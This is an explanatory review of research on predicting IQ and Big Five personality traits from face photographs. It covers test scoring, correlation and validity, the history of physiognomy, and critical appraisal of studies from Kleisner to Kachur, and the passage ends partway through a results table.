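# Predicting IQ and Personality from Facial Images: Validity, Error and the Ethics of Classification

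## What would it mean to read intelligence or personality from a face?

Physiognomy, the ancient practice of inferring a person's character or ability from the form of the face or body, largely fell out of favour after the Second World War. In recent years researchers have returned to its central question with machine learning. They train models on photographs of people who have taken an intelligence test or filled in a personality questionnaire, then check whether the models can predict the scores of people who were not in the training data. Companies already sell software that they say does something similar.

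A program that reads faces may try to predict a measured trait, which is a person's score on an IQ test or personality questionnaire, or a perceived trait, which is how intelligent, friendly or dominant the person looks to others. Someone can look clever to most strangers and score below average, and the reverse happens too. Computer-vision researchers call perceived traits "apparent", and *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of that field, treats "apparent personality" and "first impressions" as the same thing. The two tasks use similar photographs and software, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

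### How the tests produce a score

An IQ test is a set of reasoning tasks, such as completing a visual pattern, continuing a series of numbers or explaining what two words have in common. The examiner counts the correct answers and compares the total with those of a large sample of people of about the same age, so an IQ describes where a person stands relative to others. By convention the average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, is 15. If people in the sample give 40 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 48 correct answers is one standard deviation above the average and receives an IQ of 115, while someone with 32 receives 85. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

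Most personality research measures five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). People usually fill in a questionnaire about themselves. *Perception of Faces and Elaboration of Gender and Victim/Aggressor Stereotypes* describes a short one with ten statements, two for each trait. For extraversion, one statement is "I see myself as a reserved person" and the other describes someone sociable and at ease. People mark their agreement from 1 to 5. Agreeing with the first statement counts against extraversion, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. A person who answers 2 and then 5 gets 4 and 5, an average of 4.5. Longer questionnaires work the same way but have more statements per trait, which lets accidental answers cancel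 out.

An IQ test records performance, whereas a Big Five score summarises how people describe themselves and so reflects their vanity, modesty and blind spots. This difference affects anything built on the scores. Some computer-vision researchers nevertheless call self-reported personality "true" personality, a convenient term that overstates what a questionnaire can measure.

### Five terms for judging a prediction

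The correlation, r, measures how close two quantities are to a linear relation. It ranges from -1 (the paired values lie exactly on a falling straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they lie exactly on a rising one). To compute it, one converts each value to standard deviations above or below the average for that quantity, multiplies each person's two converted values, and averages the products. Suppose a program gives three people intelligence scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a test gives them 2, 1 and 3. The program ranks the top person correctly but swaps the other two, and r is 0.5.

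Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for IQ is 15 × 15 = 225. Even a predictor with r = 0.5 explains only 25 per cent of it and leaves 75 per cent unexplained. With r = 0.2, the share explained is 4 per cent.

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that is not random error. If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.9, then 90 per cent of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between the people tested and 10 per cent from chance, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given trait, or using it for a given decision. A tape measure gives the circumference of a head with almost perfect reliability, but that circumference is not a valid measure of honesty. Validity also depends on how a score is used.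 An English vocabulary test may be a valid measure of how well an adult knows English but a poor basis for judging the reasoning of someone still learning the language.

A confound is a factor, other than the trait itself, that produces the observed relation. Suppose researchers photograph university students in a studio and collect phone pictures from everyone else. If the students have higher IQs on average, a program that detects studio lighting will predict IQ. The correlation will be real but will have nothing to do with anyone's face.

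### How researchers build a face model

In *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) used a simple method to predict perceived, rather than actual, traits. They began with 183 studio portraits of white adults with neutral expressions, each paired with people's ratings of the face on attributes such as trustworthiness and dominance.

Next, an existing neural network turned each face into a list of 128 numbers. Its developer had trained it for face recognition on about three million photographs of 7,485 people. This training adjusted the network until it produced similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. No single number has an obvious meaning such as "width of the nose", but together they record much of what distinguishes one face from another. The network had no information about traits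 at this stage.

A second, much simpler model then maps the 128 numbers to a score. In a linear regression the predicted score is b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₈x₁₂₈, where the x's are the numbers for a face and the b's are weights. The software picks the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the known scores. With 128 weights and only 183 faces, the regression can fit chance features of these particular portraits. Keles and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so makes this less likely. On new faces, ridge regression reached an average rank-order correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, against 0.24 for ordinary regression on the same numbers.

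The last step is to test the model on people it has not seen, because a flexible enough model can reach a high correlation by memorising the training data. The test set has to contain different people, not just different photographs. If one picture of a woman is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can recognise her and repeat her score. Keles and colleagues also tested their models on five other collections, with different faces and different raters. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) used the same method to predict measured traits in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, with questionnaire scores in place of ratings.

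### Why impressions are easier to predict than test scores

*Interpretation of Appearance* (Wolffhechel, Fagertun and colleagues, 2014) gives the most direct comparison of the two tasks because it attempted both with the same photographs. The researchers photographed 244 students and employees of the Technical University of Denmark under fixed lighting, against a white background and at a fixed distance. About twenty other participants rated each face from 1 to 9 for how friendly, dominant, responsible or intelligent the person looked, among other traits. In addition, 226 of the people photographed completed a personality questionnaire. The researchers reduced each face to numbers describing its shape and skin texture, then tried to predict both the ratings and the questionnaire scores from those numbers.

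The method predicted perceived traits moderately well. Its best result was a correlation of 0.65 for how friendly the men looked, which is about 42 per cent of the variance. Every correlation for measured personality was below 0.20, or under 4 per cent of the variance, and more complicated models did not help. With a little over a hundred people of each sex, the study could easily have missed a weak relation between faces and questionnaire scores. It provides no evidence about measured intelligence, because the participants rated each other's apparent intelligence but nobody took an IQ test.

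The impressions also could not replace the questionnaire. The strongest correlation Wolffhechel and colleagues found between a rating and a measured trait was 0.32, and the two traits were different: women who looked emotionally stable tended to describe themselves as striving. These correlations appeared when the researchers averaged the ratings of about twenty people, but they were not statistically significant for individual judges.

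Later work with larger neural networks shows the same gap. Liao, Song and Gunes (2022), in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, tested a wide range of models on both tasks using video clips. They used a stricter version of the correlation that also penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall. Averaged over the Big Five, the best score was 0.63 for perceived personality and 0.18 for self-reported personality. Part of that difference may come from the data. The perceived-personality data has 10,000 short clips of 2,764 YouTube users, while the self-report data covers only 147 people talking and playing games in pairs. The gap is just as wide in the Danish study, which does not have this problem.

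Keles and colleagues point out a straightforward reason for the gap. People who rate a stranger's photograph have only the photograph to go on, so whatever produced their ratings is in the image, and a program given the same image can learn to reproduce them. A questionnaire score reflects years of behaviour and a person's opinion of it, and the picture may show none of this. In *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, a review of the psychological research, Sutherland and Young (2022) likewise conclude that physical cues in face images predict much of the variance in impressions.

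Even the successful predictions are less specific than their labels suggest. Keles and colleagues found that their model for "trustworthy" predicted how feminine and how criminal people judged a face to look more accurately than how trustworthy they judged it. Impressions of different traits overlap heavily, so a model named for one trait may be tracking another.

The newest systems for "apparent personality" still predict only how people are perceived. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, trained a network on more than half a million face images to predict types on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular scheme that sorts people into sixteen types. The labels are votes from a website called the Personality Database, not test results. The images come from collections such as CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, so voters may well have known something about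 the people beyond their looks. The network predicted the type with the most votes for 26 per cent of the 216 people in the test set, against 19 to 22 per cent for standard face networks. Chen and colleagues state that the predictions reflect impressions and warn against using them for high-stakes decisions.

A model of impressions can still be informative, because voters, employers and courts respond to faces. A program that predicts how competent a candidate looks may help predict how an interviewer will react. But an employer who treats the same output as a measure of the candidate's actual competence is automating the interviewer's prejudice.

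### From omens to neural networks

*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces physiognomy to ancient Mesopotamia, where Babylonians read facial features as omens of a person's future. Aristotle defended the practice, but the physician Galen complained that physiognomists noted which traits occurred together, such as a hairy chest and a quick temper, without looking for the cause. Its modern popularity began in 1775 with *Physiognomic Fragments*, in which the Swiss pastor Johann Caspar Lavater defined physiognomics as the ability "to recognize the inner nature of a person" from outward appearance. He named an "intellectual" branch of it, concerned with mental powers, and accepted clothes and household goods as evidence along with features. An English version came out in the 1790s and, according to the Mütter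 Museum's *CPP Curiosities*, went through multiple editions in the following century.

The Göttingen physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg replied to the physiognomists in 1778 with *On Physiognomy; Against the Physiognomists*. He limited the word "physiognomy" to the fixed form of the face and body, excluding passing expressions of emotion, which he thought did carry information. He granted that everything leaves traces, and that a sharper eye than ours could detect on the coast of China the effect of a pea shot into the Mediterranean. But he argued that the body records "the whiplashes of fate, climate, illness, nutrition" along with character, and that these other traces can hide those of character. He asked why nobody read a cold winter or a careless nurse from the shape of a nose. He added that character can change after the features have settled, and that if a flat nose meant malicious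 pleasure, pressing a man's nose flat ought to make him malicious.

These are good arguments against reading character with confidence, and they anticipate what statisticians now call confounding. They do not rule out a weak statistical relation, which can exist without a known mechanism and amid a lot of noise. In his comparison with the weather, Lichtenberg observed that whole academies of meteorologists could not forecast sunshine two days ahead, which forecasters now do routinely. Andrews and colleagues revive the comparison, arguing that a human life is far more complex than the weather. That is a reason to expect poor predictions, but it does not prove that prediction is impossible. A neural network could be the sharper eye that Lichtenberg imagined, but it would also pick up the effects of climate, illness and a careless nurse on the face.

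In the late nineteenth century the Italian Cesare Lombroso claimed that facial structure revealed a "born criminal type". By then physiognomy, together with phrenology (the reading of character from the skull) and eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children), was helping to justify slavery, colonial rule and racial hierarchy. Andrews and colleagues connect these ideas to the model sterilisation law drafted by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin, which American legislators adopted and Nazi Germany imitated. The Nazi regime sterilised more than 400,000 people against their will. The sterilisation laws shared with physiognomy the belief that a person's worth is fixed in the body and that experts can sort people accordingly, although they did not select victims by facial features.

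Physiognomy lost most of its public support after 1945, but machine learning has revived it. Researchers have published models that they say can detect sexual orientation, political views, criminality and personality from photographs. Andrews and colleagues object that such researchers often treat a model's accuracy as proof that facial structure reflects character, even though accuracy alone is not enough to determine which cues in the photograph the model used.

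## How well can intelligence be predicted from a photograph?

If strangers who see only a photograph can tell better than chance who scored higher on an IQ test, the photograph must contain some information about IQ, and a program could in principle learn to use it. Psychologists have tested this ability in people many times, but only a few researchers have trained programs on IQ scores, so most of the evidence comes from human judges.

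### What strangers can tell from a face

Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014), in *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, photographed 40 male and 40 female biology students in Prague against a white background, with neutral expressions and without make-up or jewellery. The students then took a test lasting more than two hours, covering verbal, numerical and figural reasoning, memory and general knowledge. Eighty-five people from outside the students' faculty rated on a seven-point scale how intelligent each face looked.

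Among the men, a higher IQ went with a higher rating. IQ accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their ratings that age and attractiveness left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45. Among the women there was no statistically significant relation. (By the usual convention a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty.)

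The result for men is weaker than it looks. Talamas, Mavor and Perrett note in *Blinded by Beauty* (2016) that it appeared only after Kleisner and colleagues controlled for attractiveness. Raters gave good-looking people much higher marks for intelligence. The two ratings correlated at 0.76 overall and at 0.90 for the women. Since attractiveness had no detectable relation to IQ in this group, it mostly added error to the intelligence ratings. An interviewer cannot make the same statistical correction when judging an applicant.

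The figure of 0.45 is also based on the average ratings of 85 people. Averaging cancels out individual raters' quirks, which makes a weak shared signal look strong. When Kleisner and colleagues calculated the correlation for each rater separately and then averaged the results, they got 0.061 for men and 0.023 for women. A correlation of 0.061 explains less than half of one per cent of the variance.

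They then looked for the source of the signal in face shape, marking 72 points on each photograph and comparing the resulting shapes with the ratings and test scores. Longer faces with wider-set eyes, larger noses and less rounded chins looked more intelligent to the raters. Face shape had no significant relation to IQ in either sex.

With 40 people in a group, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. The study could therefore reliably detect only fairly strong correlations, so a significant result for men and a non-significant one for women do not establish that men's faces reveal more about intelligence.

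Small samples may also explain an odd pattern in *Looking smart and looking good* (Zebrowitz, Hall and colleagues, 2002). Judges rated the intelligence of strangers from photographs taken at different stages of life. Their ratings were more accurate than chance for childhood and puberty, marginally so for middle adulthood, and no better than chance for adolescence and late adulthood. There is no obvious reason why faces would indicate IQ at puberty, stop doing so a few years later and start again in middle age. But if the relation is weak at every age, some age groups will reach significance and others will miss it by luck.

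### Sixteen hundred twins and siblings

In *Assessing the accuracy of perceptions of intelligence based on heritable facial features*, Lee, Hibbs and colleagues (2017) used photographs and IQ scores of 1,660 people from 833 families. Most were twins, and all had taken part in long-running studies in Brisbane or in Boulder, Colorado. The Brisbane participants were about 16 to 18 years old and took a five-part IQ test on the day they were photographed. The Boulder participants were photographed at about 22 and had taken a longer test some three years earlier. Because the tests differed, Lee and colleagues converted each score to its distance from its group's average. Twenty-one student assistants rated how intelligent the faces looked.

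The correlation between perceived intelligence and IQ was 0.15. With this many people, the margin of error runs only from about 0.10 to 0.20, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the ratings explain only about 2 per cent of the variance in IQ, too little to predict any one person's IQ well. The relation held for adolescents, and the pattern was the same in men and women, contrary to what the two smaller studies had suggested.

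If the true correlation is 0.15, a study of 40 people will find a significant result only about 15 per cent of the time. When it does, its estimate will be at least double the true value, because any correlation below 0.31 is not significant in a sample that small. Researchers need about 350 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

Lee and colleagues also tried to predict IQ from facial geometry, without raters. Two assistants marked 31 points on each photograph. Software then shifted, rotated and rescaled each set of points so that only differences in shape remained, and summarised those differences in 16 numbers per face. A regression on these numbers explained 2 per cent of the variance in IQ.

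Lee and colleagues fitted the equation and measured its accuracy on the same 1,660 people, and they report no test on new ones. In a sample of this size, a regression with 16 weights would explain about 1 per cent of the variance in IQ even if face shape had nothing to do with it. The reported 2 per cent seems to be adjusted for this already, since the predicted scores correlate with IQ at 0.17, which squares to nearly 3 per cent before adjustment. The equation would still work less well on new people from the same population, for whom a standard formula puts the correlation at about 0.12.

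Single features predicted IQ less well. Taller faces and wider-set eyes each correlated with IQ at 0.06, and nose size at 0.04, which was not significant. The raters relied most on the upward curve of the mouth, which correlated with perceived intelligence at 0.25 but with IQ at only 0.003. The openness of the eyelids showed a similar gap (0.12 and 0.01).

Face shape also explains little of the raters' modest success. Lee and colleagues estimated that the shape score accounted for about 11 per cent of the relation between ratings and IQ. The rest came from other features of the pictures, possibly skin, hair, grooming or expression.

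#### Evidence from the twins

Researchers can use twins to investigate the source of a relation between appearance and IQ. Identical twins share all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds normally share a home. If identical twins are much more alike in a trait than non-identical twins, genes probably have a large influence on it. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to two traits at once by checking whether one twin's appearance correlates with the other twin's IQ.

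In this analysis, the correlation between perceived intelligence and IQ came entirely from factors that relatives share. The family-related parts of the two measures correlated at 0.24. The remaining parts, which cover whatever differs between identical twins who grew up together, correlated at 0.002. So when one identical twin looked cleverer than the other, that twin did not tend to have the higher IQ. The shared factor could be genes that affect both face and brain, or an upbringing that affects both, for instance through nutrition. Lee and colleagues could not tell which, because a sample of 1,660 people is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.15 but too small to separate its causes.

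The relation between ratings and IQ remained after adjusting for the Brisbane participants' ancestry, which was estimated from some 600,000 genetic markers. If the ratings had merely picked up ethnic differences, this adjustment should have weakened the relation. The study reports no similar check for parents' income or education, which relatives also share.

The correlation is probably too low because the Brisbane photographs varied in head angle and expression, some were scans of film prints or negatives, and the seven raters in one of the two groups agreed only moderately with one another. Standardised photographs and more raters might give a figure somewhat above 0.15, but nothing in the study suggests it would be several times higher.

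### Are attractive people more intelligent?

Attractiveness seems to mislead judges more than any other cue, though several theories predict that it should indicate intelligence. One is that "good genes" produce both a handsome face and a capable brain. Zebrowitz and colleagues also considered that good nutrition and health care might benefit both, that intelligent people might take better care of their appearance, and that attractive children might get more encouragement. They concluded that reliance on attractiveness could explain why their judges had beaten chance. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, attractiveness accounted for about 4 per cent of the IQ differences in their data, a correlation of around 0.2.

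Using large, nationally representative samples, *Intelligence and physical attractiveness* (Kanazawa, 2011) found a correlation between intelligence and attractiveness of 0.38 among British children and 0.13 in the United States. Attractive British children scored 12.4 IQ points higher.

Those samples had a serious flaw, as Mitchem, Zietsch and colleagues (2015) explain in *No relationship between intelligence and facial attractiveness*. In one, schoolteachers rated the attractiveness of their own pupils. In the other, interviewers rated it at the end of a session in which they had also measured the person's intelligence. Raters who know that someone is bright may well find them better looking, and this alone could produce a correlation.

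Mitchem and colleagues avoided the problem by using raters who saw only photographs. Their 1,753 participants came from the same Brisbane and Boulder studies, so their results are not independent of those of Lee and colleagues. The raters agreed closely about who was attractive, but attractiveness had almost no relation to IQ. The coefficient, which can be read like a correlation, was 0.018 and not significant, whether the raters were of the same or the opposite sex. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07, but could have missed one of 0.03. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in their slightly smaller sample and found a correlation of 0.01 between attractiveness and IQ, and 0.34 between attractiveness and perceived intelligence.

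This result applies to people from the age of about 15. Earlier reviews had put the average correlation at 0.19 in children and 0.02 in adults, and Mitchem and colleagues had no children in their sample. They did argue that the older literature exaggerates the relation. Of the 41 published correlations they collected, only 17 were statistically significant and nine were negative, and the median study had 83 participants. Journals tend to prefer significant results, and a small study can reach significance only with a large correlation, so an average of published results will be too high.

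As evidence of publication bias, Mitchem and colleagues showed that smaller studies had reported larger effects. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they plotted the size of each correlation without its sign. Small samples produce larger correlations in both directions by chance, so the trend would appear even if journals published every result. If the true correlation were zero, studies of 50 people would still report correlations averaging about 0.11 in size, and studies of 500 about 0.04. Publication bias is still likely, but the near-zero result in their own large sample is a better reason to doubt a relation in adults.

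Facial symmetry, which biologists have proposed as another sign of good genes, predicts IQ little better. PsyPost (2014) reported on a study of 4,732 young Britons, led by Nicholas Pound of Brunel University, in which symmetry accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in IQ. Pound and his colleagues found no relation between symmetry and any measure of health they used, which weakens the idea that symmetry is a sign of good genes.

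### Programs trained on test scores

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Modern Physiognomy*, made one of the first attempts to predict IQ-test performance by machine learning. They photographed 186 students with neutral expressions against a white background at a university in Xiamen, China. The students took Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of 60 incomplete visual patterns. Qin and colleagues divided the students into those above the 75th percentile and the rest, which gave two groups of similar size, and had the programs assign each face to one of them.

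The researchers described the faces in two ways. The first used the positions of 21 points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and the distances and angles between them, for a total of 1,134 numbers. The second recorded the texture of the image. They condensed these descriptions to a few dozen numbers or fewer, then trained five kinds of classifier on nine-tenths of the students and tested them on the remaining tenth. Each tenth served once as the test set, and they repeated the whole procedure thirty times. They treated men and women separately.

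Accuracy ranged from 42 to 64 per cent, where guessing would be right about half the time. Of the thirty combinations of sex, description and classifier, eight were below 50 per cent and only three above 60. The successes followed no pattern. For men's face shape, for example, one classifier reached 62 per cent while the other four scored between 47 and 51. Qin and colleagues had also chosen the face-shape settings that gave each classifier its highest accuracy, which inflates those results. When they tried to predict the actual scores, the correlations stayed below 0.20. The same tests on thumbprints also failed to predict intelligence.

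Qin and colleagues concluded that predicting intelligence from the face is "difficult, if not impossible". Their data support the claim that it is difficult, but don't show that it is impossible. With a little over 90 people of each sex, a true correlation of 0.15 would reach significance only about 30 per cent of the time. The students' scores also clustered towards the top of the range, and a narrow range of scores makes any relation harder to detect. The sample was far too small for a program to learn a weak signal from hundreds of measurements, so the study doesn't show whether a larger one could predict intelligence better.

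Wei and Stillwell (2016), in *How smart does your profile image look?*, studied six times as many people and got a better result, but their program used much more than faces. They took the Facebook profile pictures of 1,122 people who had completed a 20-question matrix test through an app. About 16 per cent of the pictures showed no person, only a cartoon, an animal or a sign, and nearly a quarter showed more than one person. The program measured colours, composition, sharpness and texture as well as faces, bodies, glasses and the direction of the head. Wei and Stillwell trained it on everyone except one person, predicted that person's score, and repeated this for each of the 1,122.

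The program's predictions correlated with measured IQ at 0.27. Human ratings, from at least 24 people for each picture, correlated at 0.24, with a slightly higher correlation for men's pictures (0.25) than for women's (0.20). Given the sample size, the difference between 0.27 and 0.24 is within the margin of error. The program also had an advantage, because it had learned from more than a thousand IQ scores, while the raters had only their own ideas of what intelligent people look like.

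Many of the useful cues came from the choice of picture rather than from anatomy. People with higher scores tended to choose sharper pictures with more green, less pink, purple or red, and less space taken up by skin and faces. Glasses and smiles made people look intelligent but were unrelated to their scores. Wei and Stillwell noticed tattoos, heavy make-up, overweight bodies and Black people among the 50 pictures of those whom raters thought least intelligent. They suggest that a program might be less biased than such raters. Theirs did ignore some false cues, but they did not test whether its errors affected some groups more than others.

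A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7 per cent of the variance. Wei and Stillwell measured the program's accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It was 14.50 IQ points, compared with 14.49 for predicting the average IQ for everyone without looking at any picture. The program could rank people slightly better than chance, but its estimates of their IQ were no more accurate than that constant guess. Rescaling the estimates would have reduced the error to about 14.0 points at best, which is the standard deviation times √(1 − r²), or 14.5 × √(1 − 0.27²).

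### Since 2017

There appears to be no published model from 2025 or 2026 that predicts IQ scores from photographs of faces. The latest seems to be *Physiognomy*, a follow-up to the work of Qin and colleagues, which used a neural network that learns its own features from the pictures instead of hand-designed measurements. Current image models are far more capable than those of 2016, so the results from that year do not set a limit on what a program could learn from a large collection of photographs with matching test scores. Lee and colleagues' figure of 0.15 is not a limit either, because it measures what human raters noticed.

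Recent research on predicting intelligence by machine has used data other than photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes* (2026) predicts adolescents' test scores from scans showing which brain regions are active together while a person lies still. For crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills), the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.58. The same model reached 0.42 when random noise replaced all the brain data, leaving only background information such as demographic details. A face model needs the same comparison, because a photograph shows roughly how old someone is and usually their sex. Wei and Stillwell, whose participants were aged 14 to 69, reported only two baselines for their program, random guesses and the average score. Some of their 0.27 may therefore come from age and sex alone.

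## How well can personality be predicted from a photograph?

There is more evidence on personality than on IQ, mainly because one group has trained a neural network on the photographs and questionnaire scores of more than ten thousand people. Most earlier studies were small, and their results often conflicted.

### What strangers read from a face

When strangers rate photographs for personality, their ratings of extraversion usually come closest to how the people pictured rate themselves. Kachur and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list correlations for extraversion of 0.24 in a study of 294 photographs and 0.34 in a study of 149. The same two studies found almost no correlation for agreeableness (-0.01 and 0.04) and weak correlations for conscientiousness (0.06 and 0.16). In a third study, of 123 selfies, the correlation for extraversion was only 0.02, and the highest was 0.21, for openness.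 With 123 photographs, the margin of error is about 0.18 in either direction, so chance could explain much of the difference between the studies.

Raters' impressions of the five traits also overlap. Sutherland, Rowley and colleagues (2015), in *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces*, collected 1,000 varied photographs from the internet and had ten people rate all of them on each Big Five trait. The raters agreed with one another fairly well, but their ratings of extraversion and openness to experience correlated at 0.85. Among the men studied by Kachur and colleagues, questionnaire scores for these two traits correlated at only about 0.25. The raters seem mostly to have judged how approachable a face looked, relying heavily on smiling. Only conscientiousness ratings differed, because they also depended on how dominant the face looked. Sutherland and colleagues did not test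 whether any of these impressions were correct.

### Why averaged faces give stronger results

Some of the highest published correlations come from composite faces. A researcher might blend photographs of the ten people with the highest extraversion scores into one picture and the ten with the lowest into another, then ask raters to judge the two. Kachur and colleagues list three such studies, with correlations of 0.19, 0.56 and 0.78 for extraversion and 0.17, 0.63 and 0.06 for conscientiousness.

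Blending faces makes a weak relation easy to see. Suppose jaw width correlates with extraversion at only 0.1. The most extraverted tenth of people would then have jaws about 0.35 standard deviations wider, on average, than the least extraverted tenth. If we draw one person from each group, the extravert has the wider jaw about 60 per cent of the time, because jaws vary a great deal for other reasons. Blending ten faces from each group averages out much of that variation, and the extraverted blend has the wider jaw about 78 per cent of the time. With a hundred faces in each blend, the figure is 99 per cent. The correlation is still 0.1, so a rater who could always tell the blends apart would do little better than guess with two real people.

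Kachur and colleagues published blended photographs of the 100 highest and 100 lowest scorers on each trait. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) reprints those for conscientiousness to illustrate why a network could learn to tell personalities apart. The blends suggest that the two groups differ on average, but averaging preserves every consistent difference between them, including any in age or expression, so the pictures cannot show that bone structure is responsible.

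Experiments in which raters choose between two versions of the same face have a related weakness. Satchell, Jaeger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Reliability in First Impressions Research* that if the versions differ in only one feature, raters have no other basis for choosing. Their choices show that they can use the feature when forced to, but not that they use it when they meet someone.

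### Scanning faces in three dimensions

Differences in angle, lighting and distance between photographs could distort a comparison of face shapes. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Signatures of personality on dense 3D facial images*, avoided this problem by scanning faces in 3D. Their volunteers were 405 men and 429 women, all Han Chinese, from Fudan University in Shanghai. The volunteers took off make-up and glasses, pulled back their hair and kept a neutral expression. Each scan recorded 32,251 points on the face. The researchers discarded skin texture and compared face shape with scores from a 44-question Big Five questionnaire. They predicted each volunteer's scores with a model fitted to all the others of the same sex.

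The study used two methods. The first searched for combinations of differences in face shape that correlated with a given trait. Its predictions correlated with men's conscientiousness at 0.31, men's agreeableness at 0.23 and women's extraversion at 0.21. The second reduced the face shapes to 20 numbers without using the personality scores, then fitted a regression to those numbers. Its correlations were weaker, ranging from 0.11 to 0.21 across all five traits in men, and 0.11 for extraversion in women. Neither method predicted any other trait in women.

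Testing five traits in each sex makes ten tests, which increases the likelihood that at least one result will be significant by chance. A standard correction would require a probability below 0.005 for the strongest result, and the first method's best was 0.008. The second method's result for men's conscientiousness easily meets this threshold, so it is the most credible of the findings. The face that the first method associated with agreeable men had raised corners of the mouth and appeared to be smiling, even though the researchers had asked for neutral expressions and removed scans with obvious facial expressions.

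### The width of the face

Other researchers have looked for a single measurement that indicates character. The most popular candidate is the facial width-to-height ratio, the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the middle of the brow. A typical value is about 1.8. Studies have linked a high ratio in men to cheating, aggression and exploiting other people's trust. One of the best-known studies found a correlation of 0.54 between the ratio and time spent in the penalty box among male hockey players, but it included only 21 players.

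Kosinski (2017), in *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*, found that ten landmark studies of the ratio had an average sample size of 40. Only three reported p-values below 0.04, and suspiciously many p-values fell just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. That pattern suggests that researchers left null results unpublished or adjusted their analyses until something was significant.

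Kosinski tested the facial width-to-height ratio on 137,163 Facebook users from the United States, Britain and Canada who had taken psychological tests through an app. Software located the cheekbones, lip and brow in their profile pictures. In a smaller set of pictures, the software's measurements correlated at 0.86 with those that two assistants made by hand. He compared the ratio with scores on 55 scales, including the Big Five, impulsiveness, sense of fairness and intelligence, although only a few hundred people had taken some of the tests.

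The correlations with the Big Five ranged from 0.01 to 0.075 in size. With so many people, almost any correlation is statistically significant, so its size matters more. All five traits together accounted for 0.5 per cent of the variance in the ratio among men and 1 per cent among women. Broader-faced people described themselves as slightly more agreeable, the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest. Intelligence was not significantly related to the ratio in either sex.

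Two pictures of the same person gave ratios that correlated at only 0.60, and this measurement error would hide part of any real relation. But correcting for it and for error in the questionnaire raised one of the strongest correlations only from 0.075 to 0.101. A more serious objection is that aggressive people may not describe themselves as aggressive. *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* addresses this with a survey of more than 1,000 business executives that also collected ratings from people who knew them well. It too found very little evidence that the ratio predicts antisocial tendencies.

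The biological theory behind the ratio also looks weaker now. Some researchers proposed that male hormones produce both a broad face and aggressive behaviour. *Why a popular facial measurement fails to predict male dominance* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of nearly 2,000 faces in which the ratio did not meaningfully differ between men and women. Men did have a higher ratio in Kosinski's much larger sample, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, so the size of any sex difference is still in doubt.

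In the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Broader Faces Signal Antisocial Traits?*, Kosinski argues that it would be extraordinary if faces had no link with psychological traits, and that the links may be too complex for one ratio to capture. A neural network tests that idea better because it can combine many facial features at once.

### Training a network on twelve thousand people

Kachur and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers between 2016 and 2018 through advertisements on social networks. Participants received a free personality report instead of payment. They filled in a questionnaire with 75 statements, 15 for each Big Five trait, and uploaded several photographs of themselves. The researchers asked for good lighting, a neutral expression, no make-up and nobody else in the picture.

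25,202 people uploaded 77,346 photographs. The researchers first removed incomplete questionnaires and those with the same answer many times in a row. They also generated artificial questionnaires filled in at random, trained a statistical model to tell these from real ones, and removed 1,618 people whose answers looked random. This left 18,804 people. They then discarded photographs that showed celebrities, covered or retouched faces, heads turned too far from the camera or strong expressions, as well as those with low resolution. The final data had 12,447 people, about half the original number, and 31,367 photographs.

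This screening makes the data cleaner, but it limits the results to people who answered carefully and supplied a usable picture. When Guenzel and colleagues later ran a newer version of the software on LinkedIn photographs, it could not process about a quarter of them.

Kachur and colleagues' program worked in the same two steps as that of Keles and colleagues, but with a second neural network in place of the regression. They trained the first network, which took black-and-white pictures, on about two million photographs from the internet, and the second on the questionnaires. Because they trained separate versions for men and women, a network could not score well merely by recognising a person's sex, but it could still use age, as the participants ranged from 18 to 60.

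They kept a randomly chosen tenth of the participants, 505 men and 740 women, out of training. For each of these 1,245 people, they averaged the predictions from all the person's photographs and compared the average with the person's questionnaire scores. The table gives the correlations, with the 95 per cent margin of error in brackets.

| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.43) | 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) |
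| Neuroticism | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) |
| Extraversion | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.33) |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.30) | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.30) |
| Openness | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.21) |

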